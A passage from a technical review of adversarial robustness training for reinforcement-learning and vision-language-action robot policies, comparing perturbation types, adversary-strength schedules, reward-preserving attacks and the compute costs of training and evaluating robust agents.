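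In the main results, a constant offset of 0.03 on every command cuts π0's success to 23.0 percent, while independent random errors of up to 0.04 leave it at 63.5 percent. Random errors mostly cancel out: over 100 steps without correction, they typically add up to about 0.23, while the offset adds up to 3.

Among the undefended models, π0 was the most robust, about 28 percentage points ahead of OpenVLA on average. *DRIFT* (2026) argues that flow-matching models only appear robust, largely because existing attacks target the final action or the image features and ignore the step-by-step process that produces the action. Its own attack places a single printed pattern in view of the robot's wrist camera.

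### What training on both terms adds

The 17 test perturbations fall into four groups:

- Actions: uniform noise, Gaussian noise, a constant offset, random jumps of a command to an extreme value, and sudden spikes.
- Images: Gaussian noise, dead pixels, blur, colour changes, rotation and shifts.
- Environment: an external force of 200 newtons, distracting objects and changes in lighting.
- Instructions: synonyms, altered sentence structure, and confusing or irrelevant additions.

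Guo and colleagues also trained one version without the input term and another without the action term. The table gives average success rates on the π0 model, in percent, calculated from the paper's results for each perturbation.

| Perturbed in the test | π0 | Action term only | Input term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (5 kinds) | 44.5 | 52.8 | 48.5 | 53.3 |
| Images (6) | 62.6 | 62.0 | 87.0 | 90.0 |
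| Environment (3) | 74.8 | 74.9 | 74.0 | 76.9 |
| Instructions (3) | 80.9 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 88.5 |
| All 17 | 62.6 | 64.8 | 71.7 | 76.6 |

GRAD's experiments lack such a comparison. Training on both terms does not worsen results on either channel. On average, robustness transfers only from inputs to actions, although Guo and colleagues conclude more generally that robustness in one modality can benefit others. Training on the input term alone gives almost half of the full method's gain against action errors. With the action term alone, there is no average gain on images, because the policy handles dead pixels better (from 20.8 to 40.8 percent) but rotated, shifted or recoloured images worse. Erdem and Üre tested smaller policies and found no transfer in either direction.

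The paper's best-known figures are gains over BYOVLA of 12.6 points on π0 and 10.4 on OpenVLA. BYOVLA is an earlier defence that uses other large models to paint over distracting parts of the image, and it takes about 50 times as long to run. The gains over the undefended models are 14.0 points on π0 and 13.2 on OpenVLA. Image perturbations account for more than two thirds of the total gain on π0, and noisy images and dead pixels alone account for nearly half of the gain on OpenVLA.

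Part of the gain on images comes from training on the same kinds of corruption used in the tests. Under the external force, which Guo and colleagues say was absent from training, success rises only from 37.1 to 40.8 percent. Without the bandit rule, the average drops from 76.6 to 69.3 percent. A simpler version that trains only on randomly chosen input corruptions scores 61.8 percent, slightly below undefended π0.

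To test input and output perturbations together, Guo and colleagues randomly paired one of each. Their method beat π0 by 14.5 points and BYOVLA by 10.4.

The real-world experiments used a Fairino FR5 arm and four tasks, such as placing bread on a plate, with 25 demonstrations per task. Without perturbation, every method succeeded in every trial. The perturbations included altered motor calibration, interference on the control line, extra lights, and spoken instructions with dialect or odd word order. Over ten trials per task for each group of perturbations, the method's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than the best competitor's. Much of this lead comes from the shortage of data. On one task, increasing the number of demonstrations from 25 to 100 raised π0's success rate from 37.5 to 65.0 percent and the defended model's from 92.5 to 95.0 percent.

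None of these tests measures worst-case robustness. The noises are mostly random, the offset always points in the same direction whatever the policy does, and the "adversarial" instructions are confusing wordings that nobody optimized against the model. The paper's formal definition of robustness is also an average over perturbations. Nobody trained an attacker, or even ran PGD, against the finished policy, so its success rate under the attacks it was trained to resist is unknown.

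### Reinforcement learning under random noise

Hongyin Zhang and colleagues start from OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, with weights already fine-tuned by RIPT-VLA, an earlier reinforcement learning method. Their algorithm is a version of PPO without a critic. The robot attempts a task several times from the same starting point, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others. If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets a score of 1 and each failure gets −1/3. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely.

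During the attempts, image corruptions change what the policy sees, and Gaussian noise changes what the arm does. No adversary chooses these perturbations. One variant uses a curriculum that raises the noise when the average success rate exceeds 80 percent and lowers it when the rate drops below 60 percent.

The method's two penalties come from three theorems. Each one bounds the gap between the expected return of an expert policy and that of the trained policy:

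- Observation perturbations: gap ≤ C · (ε_offline + λε_s)
- Action noise: gap ≤ C · (ε_offline + Σδ_i + σ√d)
- Both: gap ≤ C · (ε_offline + Σδ_i + λε_s + σ√d)

Here ε_offline is the distance between the initial policy and the expert, λ is the steepest slope of the policy's action with respect to its observation, and δ_i is how far the i-th training update moves the policy. The action noise has standard deviation σ in each of d commands, so its average length is at most σ√d. The factor C is of order H·L_r·L_f^H, where H is the number of steps, and L_r and L_f limit how fast the reward and the next state, respectively, change with the current state and action.

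The proof tracks the distance between the robot's path and the expert's. At each step, the policy's action differs from the expert's by at most the sum of λε_s from the false observation, the difference between the two policies, and the noise. The dynamics then multiply the accumulated distance by up to L_f. The sum λε_s + σ√d has the same form as Lε_s + ε_a, the earlier bound on how much a joint adversary can change an executed action. The observation term covers even the worst false observation within the budget, but the action term describes an average over random noise. The proof would need only a small change, replacing σ√d with ε_a√d, to cover an adversary that could change every command by up to ε_a.

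The bound guarantees very little. With L_f = 1.05 and an episode of 240 steps, L_f^H is above 120,000, while success rates can't differ by more than 1. The theorems also assume that the reward varies smoothly, but a success-or-failure reward jumps from 0 to 1. For stable dynamics, with L_f below 1, a corollary replaces the exponential factor with 1/(1 − L_f). However, the proof has a gap because it compares the two policies' actions in the same state, although the robot and the expert are in different states by then. It therefore omits how the expert's action changes between those states. Including that change would make the distance between the states grow faster, and L_f below 1 would no longer be enough to guarantee the corollary's bound.

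### The two penalties

The *Jacobian penalty* aims to reduce λ. It is the average of

min( ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖², G_max ),

the squared rate at which the log-probability of an action changes with the observation, capped at G_max. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise of fixed size to a mean action, the uncapped average equals the squared slope of the mean divided by the variance of the noise. SA-PPO's penalty reduces to the same quantity, up to a constant, when the budget is small. With a larger budget the two differ, because the Jacobian penalty measures only the slope at the observation itself.

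Two choices weaken the link between the penalty and false images. Computing the gradient down to the pixels takes too much memory, so Hongyin Zhang and colleagues compute it at an internal representation, after the model has processed the image. The penalty therefore doesn't account for small pixel changes that cause large changes in that representation. The second choice is the cap. A sample above G_max adds only a constant to the loss, so the penalty does nothing to reduce the policy's sensitivity where it is highest.

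The *smoothness penalty* is the average of

‖μ_new(s) − μ_old(s)‖²,

the squared distance between the mean actions before and after an update. Hongyin Zhang and colleagues present it as protection against action perturbations, because Σδ_i appears in the theorem about action noise. But Σδ_i would be there without any noise. It measures how far training has moved the policy, even if it moved towards the expert, and the bound is lowest when there is no training at all. The term that does come from action noise is σ√d. They call it irreducible, and neither penalty affects it.

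The effect of actuator errors is irreducible only in the bound. The controller in the one-dimensional system reduced this effect by correcting the errors, but the theorems contain no term for such corrections. A smaller λ is always better in the theorems, so they don't capture the conflict between the observation and action channels. Any real gain against action noise therefore needs another explanation, most likely that the policy was trained under noise.

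### Results with one and both kinds of noise

The table shows average success rates over the four LIBERO suites, in percent. RIPT-VLA is ordinary reinforcement learning, without the penalties.

| Test | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | With penalties | With penalties and curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five image corruptions | 80.6 | 80.8 | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Gaussian action noise, 0.1 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
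| Gaussian action noise, 0.2 | 52.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 | 53.3 |
| Gaussian action noise, 0.3 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.8 |
| Image rotation and action noise of 0.1 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 82.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning barely improves performance on corrupted images. This is consistent with earlier work, cited in *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026), in which reinforcement learning did no better than imitation learning on visual tests. Under action noise, RIPT-VLA does worse than the model it started from. The method with penalties makes up this drop and averages about one point higher than OpenVLA-OFT.

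In the joint test, adding the penalties without the curriculum raises RIPT-VLA's success rate by half a percentage point. With about 2,000 attempts per method, chance could easily produce such a difference. The curriculum adds another 3.4 points, nearly all of it from the Object suite, where success rises from 68.2 to 82.0 percent. Hongyin Zhang and colleagues also report that removing either penalty lowers success. They ran this check on the Goal suite, where the version with the curriculum does worse than RIPT-VLA in the joint test, at 79.2 percent against 82.2.

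We can't tell from these results whether the two kinds of noise reinforce each other. On the Long suite, RIPT-VLA succeeds in 51.0 percent of attempts when only the image is rotated and in 72.2 percent when action noise is added. Both versions of the new method improve by a similar amount, while OpenVLA-OFT, which has no reinforcement learning, gets worse. Extra noise shouldn't make a long task easier, so the reinforcement learning models were probably trained under different noise for the two tests.

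A smaller experiment started with a model trained on the Goal suite and trained it further on new tasks with rotated images and action noise of 0.15. The method improved success by 8 points on opening a drawer and 16 on placing a bowl, while RIPT-VLA got worse with the extra training.

### Worst-case search and reinforcement learning remain apart

| | Guo and colleagues | Hongyin Zhang and colleagues |
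|---|---|---|
| Training | Imitation of demonstrations | Online reinforcement learning |
| Observation perturbations in training | Most harmful kind, plus PGD noise | Random, plus a sensitivity penalty |
| Action perturbations in training | PGD, on the demonstrated action | Random, on the executed action |
| Joint test | Random pairs of perturbations | Image rotation with Gaussian action noise |
| Worst-case test | None | None |

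Each of the two methods has features that the other lacks. GRAD combines worst-case search, reinforcement learning and attacks on both observations and actions, but only for bodies simulated in MuJoCo. No 2026 successor appears to bring all three to a VLA. *What to Ignore, What to React* describes the method of Hongyin Zhang and colleagues as the closest to its own and also uses PPO, but addresses only visual changes. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) compares its method with that of Guo and colleagues and trains on corrupted images and text, but not on perturbed actions. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) lists six defences for these models and examines whether what one policy learns from such training can protect another policy that did not receive it. For testing, *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compares the robustness of seven public models across the whole chain from input to action.

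Combining the two approaches is difficult with flow matching because PPO requires the probability of each action. A flow-matching model doesn't provide this, since it follows a fixed path from the initial noise to the action. In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) use an existing remedy that adds a little randomness to each step. Every step then has a known Gaussian probability, so PPO can train the whole sequence of steps.

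One 2025 method fine-tunes π0.5, the successor to π0, with PPO and blends random photographs into the camera images. Its main result suggests caution about training on false observations. When both the actor and the critic received the altered images, success on the training tasks was 0.8 percent, compared with 93.2 percent for training on clean images. When only the critic received them, success rose to 98.0 percent, and average success on visually altered tasks rose from 73.9 to 81.7 percent.

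But the robot in these experiments always acted on clean images, and PPO used the altered ones only later, when it updated the networks. The actor was therefore trained on altered images paired with actions it had chosen from the clean versions. Grooten and Vanschoren think this made it favour too many bad actions, so that PPO clipped too many of its updates. In ATLA and GRAD, the policy learns from the same false observation it acted on, so this mismatch doesn't arise. Hongyin Zhang and colleagues added their noise while the robot was acting, and their training didn't collapse.

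## Choosing how strong the adversary should be

Training can fail because the perturbations are too strong. A walker that falls every few steps collects little reward whatever it does, so its rewards don't distinguish good actions from bad ones. If the perturbations are too weak, the policy learns little more than it would from ordinary training.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) varied the adversary's weight in Tessler and colleagues' noisy model, where the executed action is a weighted average of the agent's action and the adversary's. With a weight of 0.2, clean return fell sharply on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but most policies coped better with changed masses. A weight of 0.01 preserved clean return but gave less robustness.

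### The price in clean return

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) measured the trade-off for false observations at the usual budgets. Each cell gives the clean return, then the lowest return across six attacks.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
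| Against the strongest adversary | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |

Worst-case training reduced the clean return by 32 to 72 percent. Much of this loss seems avoidable, since Sun and colleagues' PA-AD agent for HalfCheetah did far better on both measures with the same budget.

Li and colleagues attribute the loss of clean performance to the difficulty of searching for a policy. Their theory assumes that no allowed false observation changes the best action, in which case one policy is optimal both with and without the adversary. The strongest adversary creates many points where training gets stuck because no small change to the policy improves its worst case. Their method, BARPO, adjusts the adversary's strength during training to avoid these points, and they report that it consistently outperforms plain worst-case training. Their assumption fails in the one-dimensional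 system from the start of the report, where any false reading changes the best command, so some loss of clean performance can be unavoidable.

Many researchers still set the strength by hand. *UACER* (2025) tunes the adversary's force for each task and caps it to prevent the policy from collapsing. GRAD raises its budgets gradually, and *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) does the same with its observation budget for drones. A preset schedule can't respond to how well the policy is learning. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) compared a steadily rising probability of perturbation with one that depended on the policy's performance, keeping the average exposure equal. The adaptive version better preserved the policy's performance in unperturbed conditions.

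### Reward-preserving attacks

These schedules apply the same strength everywhere, but the harm from an error depends on where it happens. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a narrow bridge in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. An agent in an open field can recover from a badly wrong observation, but the same error on the bridge may be fatal. Training should teach the agent to avoid the bridge if there is another route. Otherwise, the attack has to be weak enough on the bridge for the agent to get across.

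Their condition limits how much achievable reward an attack may remove. For action a in state s, let Q_clean be the best achievable value without an attack, Q_worst the best achievable value against the strongest allowed attack, and Q_ξ the best achievable value against a particular attack ξ. The attack is *α-reward-preserving* if

Q_ξ(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)].

At α = 0, every attack within the budget qualifies, while at α = 1, only attacks that don't reduce performance qualify. The condition applies to a policy that has adapted to the attack, so an attack can qualify even if it badly hurts the current policy.

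Suppose an agent can take a bridge or a detour, with these values:

| Route | Clean | Worst case | Lowest value allowed at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 100 | 20 | 68 |
| Detour | 90 | 60 | 78 |

If the attacks push both values down to the limit, the agent prefers the detour. Schott and colleagues show that, apart from a correction term, the agent prefers a safer choice when its advantage under the worst-case attack exceeds α/(1 − α) times its disadvantage without attacks. Here the worst-case advantage is 40, which exceeds the threshold of 1.5 × 10 = 15.

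A larger budget can remove this preference. If the strongest attack reduces the reward on both routes to zero, the limits become 60 for the bridge and 54 for the detour, and the agent takes the bridge again. Schott and colleagues prove more generally that when the strongest attack destroys all reward, the best policy under the limited attack is the ordinary optimal policy. Training can then teach the agent to recover from errors, but not to prefer safer routes.

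### Setting the strength in each state

For neural networks, Schott and colleagues separate an attack's direction from its strength η. An existing gradient attack supplies the direction. To choose the strength, the program does the following at each step:

1. One critic estimates the return with no attack and the return with the maximum strength, η_B, at every step. A weighted average of the two, with weight α on the first, gives the limit.
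2. A second critic estimates the return if the adversary uses strength η now and reward-preserving attacks afterwards. The program tries 40 strengths, starting at η_B and shrinking by a quarter each time, and keeps the largest one that satisfies the limit, η*.
3. The program draws the actual strength from an exponential distribution that stays below η* 99 percent of the time.

Nobody knows the best policy against each attack, so both critics evaluate a slowly updated copy of the current policy. The rule therefore preserves a share of the return this copy can achieve, and the return the agent could achieve after more training might be different.

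The random draw also makes most attacks much weaker than the limit, since the average strength is about η*/4.6. With η_B = 0.3, the setting that worked best, the average can't exceed about 0.065. Occasional draws can go above η_B, up to 0.5, and allowing this also helped.

In the deep-learning experiments, Schott and colleagues perturbed only observations and used one task, HalfCheetah. They started from a SAC agent trained for 20 million steps and fine-tuned it for 30 million more, with three random seeds per setting. The budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so its values aren't directly comparable with the box budgets used elsewhere. They tested attack strengths from 0 (no attack) to 0.2.

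Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good returns across this range, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained at one constant strength did well mainly near that strength. Drawing the strength uniformly at random gave broader robustness, but the agent with α = 0.6 had higher returns with and without the main attack. Under other attacks, agents trained at particular strengths sometimes did slightly better than the α = 0.6 agent. The paper shows these returns only in charts.

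It is unclear how much of the gain comes from adapting to the state, because the method also differs from the uniform baseline in using an exponential distribution, which mixes many weak attacks with a few strong ones. No baseline used that distribution without the state-dependent limit. The test attacks were random or took a single gradient step, and nobody trained a new adversary against the finished policies.

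Schott and colleagues also give an algorithm for attacks on the dynamics, which could include altered actions, but they tested these attacks only in a small grid world with known rules. There, ordinary worst-case planning avoided the path to the goal, while the reward-preserving version with α = 0.3 reached the goal. They didn't test a joint attack.

### Adjusting action perturbations during training

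Liu and colleagues' method, A2P, adjusts ε, the adversary's weight in the noisy model, during training. They describe the adjustment as following the agent's current relative performance, but the formula measures the distance d = ‖a − ā‖ between the agent's action a and the adversary's action ā, not the return. A2P keeps a moving average D of this distance, with weight β on the old average, and updates

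ε ← ε + c · sgn(D − d) · σ(|D − d|),

where c is a step size and D is the average before the latest distance enters it. The paper doesn't define σ, but it is probably the sigmoid function, which rises from 0.5 towards 1 here. If D = 1, d = 0.8 and c = 0.01, ε rises from 0.1 to about 0.1055.

The formula strengthens the adversary when its action is unusually close to the agent's, but the text says A2P weakens it in that case. The formula seems more sensible. The executed action moves by εd, where ε is the adversary's strength and d is the distance between the two actions, so lowering ε when d is large keeps that movement steadier.

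Liu and colleagues trained SAC agents on Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Humanoid and tested them on 121 combinations of mass and friction per task. A2P did better overall than plain SAC and training with a fixed ε on all four tasks, especially Hopper and Walker. Its clean return stayed close to SAC's on most tasks, while a fixed ε lowered it. A2P also did better than choosing ε at random.

A smaller test on Hopper casts some doubt on the explanation. With β = 0.5, the agent scored 3,043 without an attack and 2,621 under false observations. With β = 1, it scored 2,972 and 2,566, differences well within the spread of the results. At β = 1, the average D stays at its starting value of zero, so the printed formula lowers ε until the adversary disappears. If the program followed the formula, an agent trained almost without an adversary did about as well as the one trained with β = 0.5. This is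 the only test of A2P on false observations, and it includes no separately trained SAC agent for comparison.

### Attacking only at critical moments

An adversary can also be limited in how often it attacks. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARRL, a method that the paper uses to train a simulated car to turn left across traffic while an adversary can falsify its observations at no more than 5 of an episode's 30 steps. The policy controls only the car's acceleration.

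At each step, the adversary sees the true state, the car's intended action and the number of attacks left. It decides whether to attack and which acceleration to provoke, then uses a gradient search for a false observation that makes the policy choose that acceleration, much as in PA-AD. The adversary is rewarded only for a collision, while the car's reward combines speed and safety, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

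The adversary trains with PPO, which has one objective J_when for the decision to attack and another, J_what, for the provoked acceleration:

J = J_when + x J_what, with x = 1 at attacked steps and 0 otherwise.

The second part therefore learns nothing from steps where its choice had no effect. The car's policy trains with SAC. Half of each training batch comes from attacked steps, although these make up at most a sixth of an episode. At those steps, a constraint similar in purpose to those of Andam and colleagues limits how far the false observation can change the policy's action.

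The table shows the percentage of successful turns. Constrained SAC is an existing method with an explicit safety limit, and DARRL trains against attacks at every step.

| Observation budget | PPO | Constrained SAC | DARRL | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100.0 | 96.3 | 81.7 | 100.0 |
| 0.03 | 17.8 | 68.0 | 48.2 | 96.3 |
| 0.05 | 12.7 | 48.2 | 42.2 | 95.6 |
| 0.07 | 10.0 | 38.7 | 34.8 | 61.3 |

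Wei and colleagues' headline figure is a collision rate at least 22.66 percent lower than the baselines', which matches the gap in percentage points at a budget of 0.07. CARRL's car is also more cautious, averaging 10.98 metres per second without attacks, 15 percent slower than PPO's. The comparison favours CARRL because only CARRL was trained against this kind of sparse attack.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. They give the adversary the reward −(r + R(s)), where r is the agent's reward and R(s) grows as a walker's posture or speed becomes more dangerous, so the adversary loses reward when the walker is already close to falling. On a walking task, this led to higher returns than ignoring the risk, whereas strengthening attacks in dangerous states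 made training unstable.

The two results are compatible if an attack's usefulness for training depends on whether the agent can still recover. A car approaching a gap in traffic can brake, so it can learn from an attack there to leave more room. A walker that is already toppling may have no good action left to learn.

### What happens to the worst-case claim

A policy that withstands a limited adversary may still fail against the full one. In the one-dimensional system with ε_s = 1, training against actuator errors of at most 0.05 selects k = 0, although k = 0.9 is better if the real error can reach 0.2.

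Schott and colleagues accept that their rule optimizes a compromise between clean and worst-case performance. They describe α as the weight between the two, with the worst case counting for more when α is below 0.5. They justify this by arguing that the strongest attack may make the task impossible even for an optimal policy, leaving nothing useful to learn. Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that adjusting the attack's strength does not change the best robust policy, but this relies on their assumption about the best action.

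Wei and colleagues argue that dangerous disturbances are rare on real roads, and they also tested CARRL against attacks at every step. They report that its collision rate was 26.83 percent lower than a version trained on such attacks, and its success rate 6.5 percent lower. Since both rates were lower, more of CARRL's episodes must have ended with the car still waiting or crossing. A left turn may also have so few critical moments that an adversary limited to five attacks can cover most of them, making it nearly as strong as an unlimited one.

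The limit in training doesn't have to apply in testing, where evaluators can still use attackers with the full budgets.

### One limit and two budgets

For a joint adversary, Schott and colleagues' rule no longer picks a single strength. Suppose the value of a state is 100 without an attack, a full observation attack costs 50, a full action attack costs 30, and the losses are proportional to strength and add up. The worst case is then 20. At α = 0.6 the value must stay at 68 or above, so the adversary may remove 32 points. It can do so in many ways:

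| Share of ε_s used | Share of ε_a used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 0 | 32 |
| 40% | 40% | 32 |
| 4% | 100% | 32 |

Expressing each strength as a share of its own budget removes the units but doesn't determine which row to use. The first row trains the policy only on false readings, and the last almost only on actuator errors. Using the same share of both budgets is simple, and in the one-dimensional system it leaves the best k unchanged because both errors shrink by the same factor. Varying the split between episodes would expose the policy to more combinations. A designer could also let the adversary choose the split, but every row here has the same predicted harm, so small errors in the critic would determine the adversary's choice.

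The designer must also choose between one limit on the combined loss and separate limits for observations and actions. Separate limits are risky when the two kinds of error reinforce each other, as with the cart that survived either error alone but fell off the ledge under both. A combined limit needs a critic that takes both strengths as inputs, and 40 candidates for each would make 1,600 pairs per state. The adversary must also set the observation strength before the policy acts, but it can wait to see the action before setting the action strength.

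A2P's rule would need a new measure of distance for observations, such as how far the false reading moves the policy's action. Counting attacks, as CARRL does, avoids the problem of units, but the designer has to decide whether perturbing both channels in one step counts as one attack or two. *STA* (2026), a method for testing driving policies, shares one attack budget between several types of sensor and learns when to attack and which type to perturb. Adding the actuators as another option would give a joint adversary that attacks only one channel at a time, like the adversary in GRAD's preprint.

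## What it costs to generate the perturbations

Checking 1,600 pairs of strengths in every state takes 1,600 forward passes through a small critic per state, but a GPU can run them as a single batch. Ten steps of PGD need only ten gradient passes, but each has to wait for the result of the one before. A learned adversary needs little or no search when it attacks, but training it first takes millions of steps in the environment.

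### What to count

The resources a method uses fall into five categories: extra environment steps, gradient passes, extra networks to train, wall-clock time and hardware. A gradient pass here means running one observation forward and then back through the networks to find how a small change in the perturbation would change the harm. Training and evaluation need separate accounts because a method that takes few resources to train can take as many to test as any other.

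| Source of the perturbations | Extra environment steps in training | Work per perturbation | Extra networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | None | 2 to 20 gradient passes | None, or a critic |
| Learned adversary | As many as the agent's, or more | One forward pass; PA-AD adds a gradient search | The adversary's policy and critic |
| Population of adversaries | Training for each new adversary, plus games to fill the payoff table | As for a learned adversary | New policies on both sides in every round |
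| Closed form (rFVI) | None, but it needs a model to simulate | A formula | None |
| Worst-case bound (WocaR-RL) | None | Limits on the action, then 50 gradient passes | A worst-case critic |

An attacker that plans with a learned model falls between these cases because it needs some data from the environment. For Pham and colleagues, 200,000 samples were enough on Ant.

### Gradient passes against environment steps

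Suppose a policy trains for 10 million environment steps and PGD attacks it at every step, with ten gradient steps for the observation and then ten for the action. The search adds

10 million × (10 + 10) = 200 million gradient passes

and no environment steps. An alternating scheme that gives the adversary as many steps as the agent adds 10 million environment steps instead. It also needs gradient passes to train the adversary. If PPO goes through each batch of experience ten times, that makes 100 million.

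If all gradient passes take the same time, PGD is faster whenever one environment step takes longer than ten passes. A fast simulator may not meet this condition, but a real robot does. At 50 commands per second, 10 million extra steps would take the robot 56 hours. PGD would add no robot time if its 20 passes fit into the 20 milliseconds between commands.

In practice, a PGD pass takes more time per observation during an episode than during a training update, because it can process only the observations the simulators are producing at that moment, while an update handles hundreds of stored observations at once. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* found that running PGD at every environment step took too much computation. VALT-EPS therefore collects its data under random noise and runs PGD only during updates, with two PGD steps instead of ten.

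VALT-EPS updates its networks after every environment step, using a batch of 256 observations. If it searches once for the critic and once for the actor, a run of 1 million steps on HalfCheetah needs 4 million batched passes, equivalent to about 1 billion passes on single observations. The single-observation count is five times the one in the example above, even though VALT-EPS was designed to limit computation. Gradient-pass counts are therefore hard to interpret without the batch size.

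Generating perturbations also takes more computation on larger networks. Guo and colleagues ran only three PGD steps per training example, but on models with billions of parameters. In π0, a perturbed action affects only the action module, so a program can in principle process the image once and reuse the result. Pixel noise changes the image, so every step of the search for it has to go through the whole model. Both kinds of perturbation are generated only during training, whereas BYOVLA, the defence that repaints the image, slows the robot down every time it acts.

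### Environment steps in one study

The VALT study gives step counts for several methods on the same tasks, in millions:

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with or without the sensitivity penalty | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| ATLA or PA-AD training | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| WocaR-RL | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| SAC, with or without the penalty | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| VALT | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
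| SAC against an adversary trained with PPO | 6 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 13 |

VALT needs between a twentieth and about a seventh of ATLA's steps. Much of this saving comes from SAC, which needs far fewer steps than PPO even without an adversary. The last row shows what VALT itself saves, because there the VALT study paired a SAC agent with an adversary trained by PPO. That adversary needed about 5 million steps of its own, or 10 million on Ant. On Hopper this is ten times what the agent used. Even with the extra steps, this pairing had a lower worst score than VALT-EPS on all four tasks, though by only 14 points on Hopper.

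WocaR-RL also avoids extra environment steps, but its efficiency may not carry over to other algorithms. The same study built a SAC version that used five gradient steps per search to keep the computing time realistic. Training went well at first, then collapsed on all four tasks as the attack strength rose.

### One baseline with three step counts

Liang and colleagues say in the WocaR-RL paper that alternating training doubles the computation and the number of samples. They report that WocaR-RL needed about half the samples and half the running time of PA-AD training on Walker2d. By the VALT study's counts, WocaR-RL needed a fifth of the samples. The GRAD paper lists 2 million steps for ATLA and 10 million for GRAD on the easier tasks, and 10 million and 20 million on the harder ones.

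For Walker2d, alternating training took 2 million steps in the GRAD paper and 10 million in the VALT study. If WocaR-RL also used 2 million steps in its original experiments, alternating training took about 4 million there. Some of the difference may come from how steps are counted, since the VALT study includes the adversary's steps as well as the agent's, and the GRAD paper doesn't specify whose steps it counts.

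ATLA's shorter training may explain GRAD's lead. In the VALT study, ATLA trained for as many steps as GRAD had, but the results don't show whether the longer training helps. These ATLA agents had lower worst scores than the ATLA agents in GRAD's preprint on three of the four tasks that both papers covered, though they also faced a larger set of attackers.

### Training time

Liang and colleagues report that training GRAD on a single V100 GPU took around 20 hours for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and around 40 hours for Ant and Humanoid. This works out to about 140 environment steps per second in both groups. Training took about as long against observation attacks as against action attacks. The paper gives no separate time for attacks on both observations and actions.

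These times are for one agent, and they add up to about 140 GPU-hours across the five tasks. Liang and colleagues trained ten agents for each set-up, which takes about 1,400 GPU-hours. Repeating this for observation, action and mixed attacks brings the total to about 4,200, if mixed attacks take no longer. Because training takes so long, they first chose GRAD's settings on Inverted Pendulum, a far simpler task. Those settings may not suit Humanoid, so GRAD might do better with more tuning.

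Filling the payoff table also takes more environment steps as the population grows. With ten policies on each side, the table has 100 entries. If each entry takes 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, filling it takes 2 million steps, a fifth of what GRAD uses for training on the easier tasks.

Andam and colleagues provide the best-controlled comparison of training times, because they ran all eight methods for 2 million steps with the same network size on Intel Xeon CPUs.

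| Training | Hours |
|---|---|
| SA penalty | 2.19 |
| Radial | 2.40 |
| WocaR-RL without penalty | 2.49 |
| RaC-SA | 2.50 |
| Radial with SA penalty | 2.53 |
| WocaR-RL with SA penalty | 2.76 |
| RaC-Radial | 3.01 |
| RaC-Mono | 3.21 |

WocaR-RL took only 18 minutes longer than the SA penalty. If Andam and colleagues kept its original 50 gradient steps for each transition, the search alone took at least 100 million gradient passes within two and a half hours. This is plausible because the passes run in batches through a small critic. Convex relaxation also takes little compute for networks of this size, since it needs only a constant multiple of the compute used to run the policy. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial took 19 and 29 minutes longer than the penalty methods they build on, because the program has to balance two gradients at each policy update.

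GRAD took 20 hours to train, eight times as long as WocaR-RL's 2.5, but it also trained for five times as many steps. The remaining factor of 1.6 doesn't show how much training time the population adds, because GRAD ran on a GPU and used networks with memory, while Andam and colleagues used CPUs and simpler networks.

rFVI's costs are of a different kind, because the computing time goes into simulating the model. A figure in hours for a pendulum would say little about Humanoid, which the method has never attempted.

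### Testing can cost far more than training

Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers per method and task because learned attackers are sensitive to their settings. By their count, earlier studies trained 30, 50 or 216.

| Attack | Attackers | CPU-hours | Minutes per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-AD | 1,296 | 935 | 43 |
| Learned adversary from the ATLA paper | 600 | 275 | 28 |
| Robust Sarsa, which trains its own value function | 432 | 172 | 24 |
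| All | 2,328 | 1,382 | 36 |

Running eight methods on three tasks took about 33,168 CPU-hours in total, or nearly four years on one processor. This excludes the search for training settings and the tests used to choose which agents to report.

The hours in the two tables are in different units because a training run may use several processor cores at once. Even if the slowest method used 16 cores throughout, training one policy would take 51 CPU-hours, and testing it would still take 27 times as many. WocaR-RL trains without an attacker, but this doesn't reduce the computation needed for testing.

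Evaluators can save compute by filtering out weak agents before running further attacks. Andam and colleagues first ran 40 Robust Sarsa attackers against each candidate, which takes about 16 CPU-hours at the average rate, and discarded the agents that did badly. Such a filter can miss weaknesses that only another kind of attack exposes. For example, their RaC-Radial agent for HalfCheetah scored 4,681 under Robust Sarsa but 3,728 under the learned adversary.

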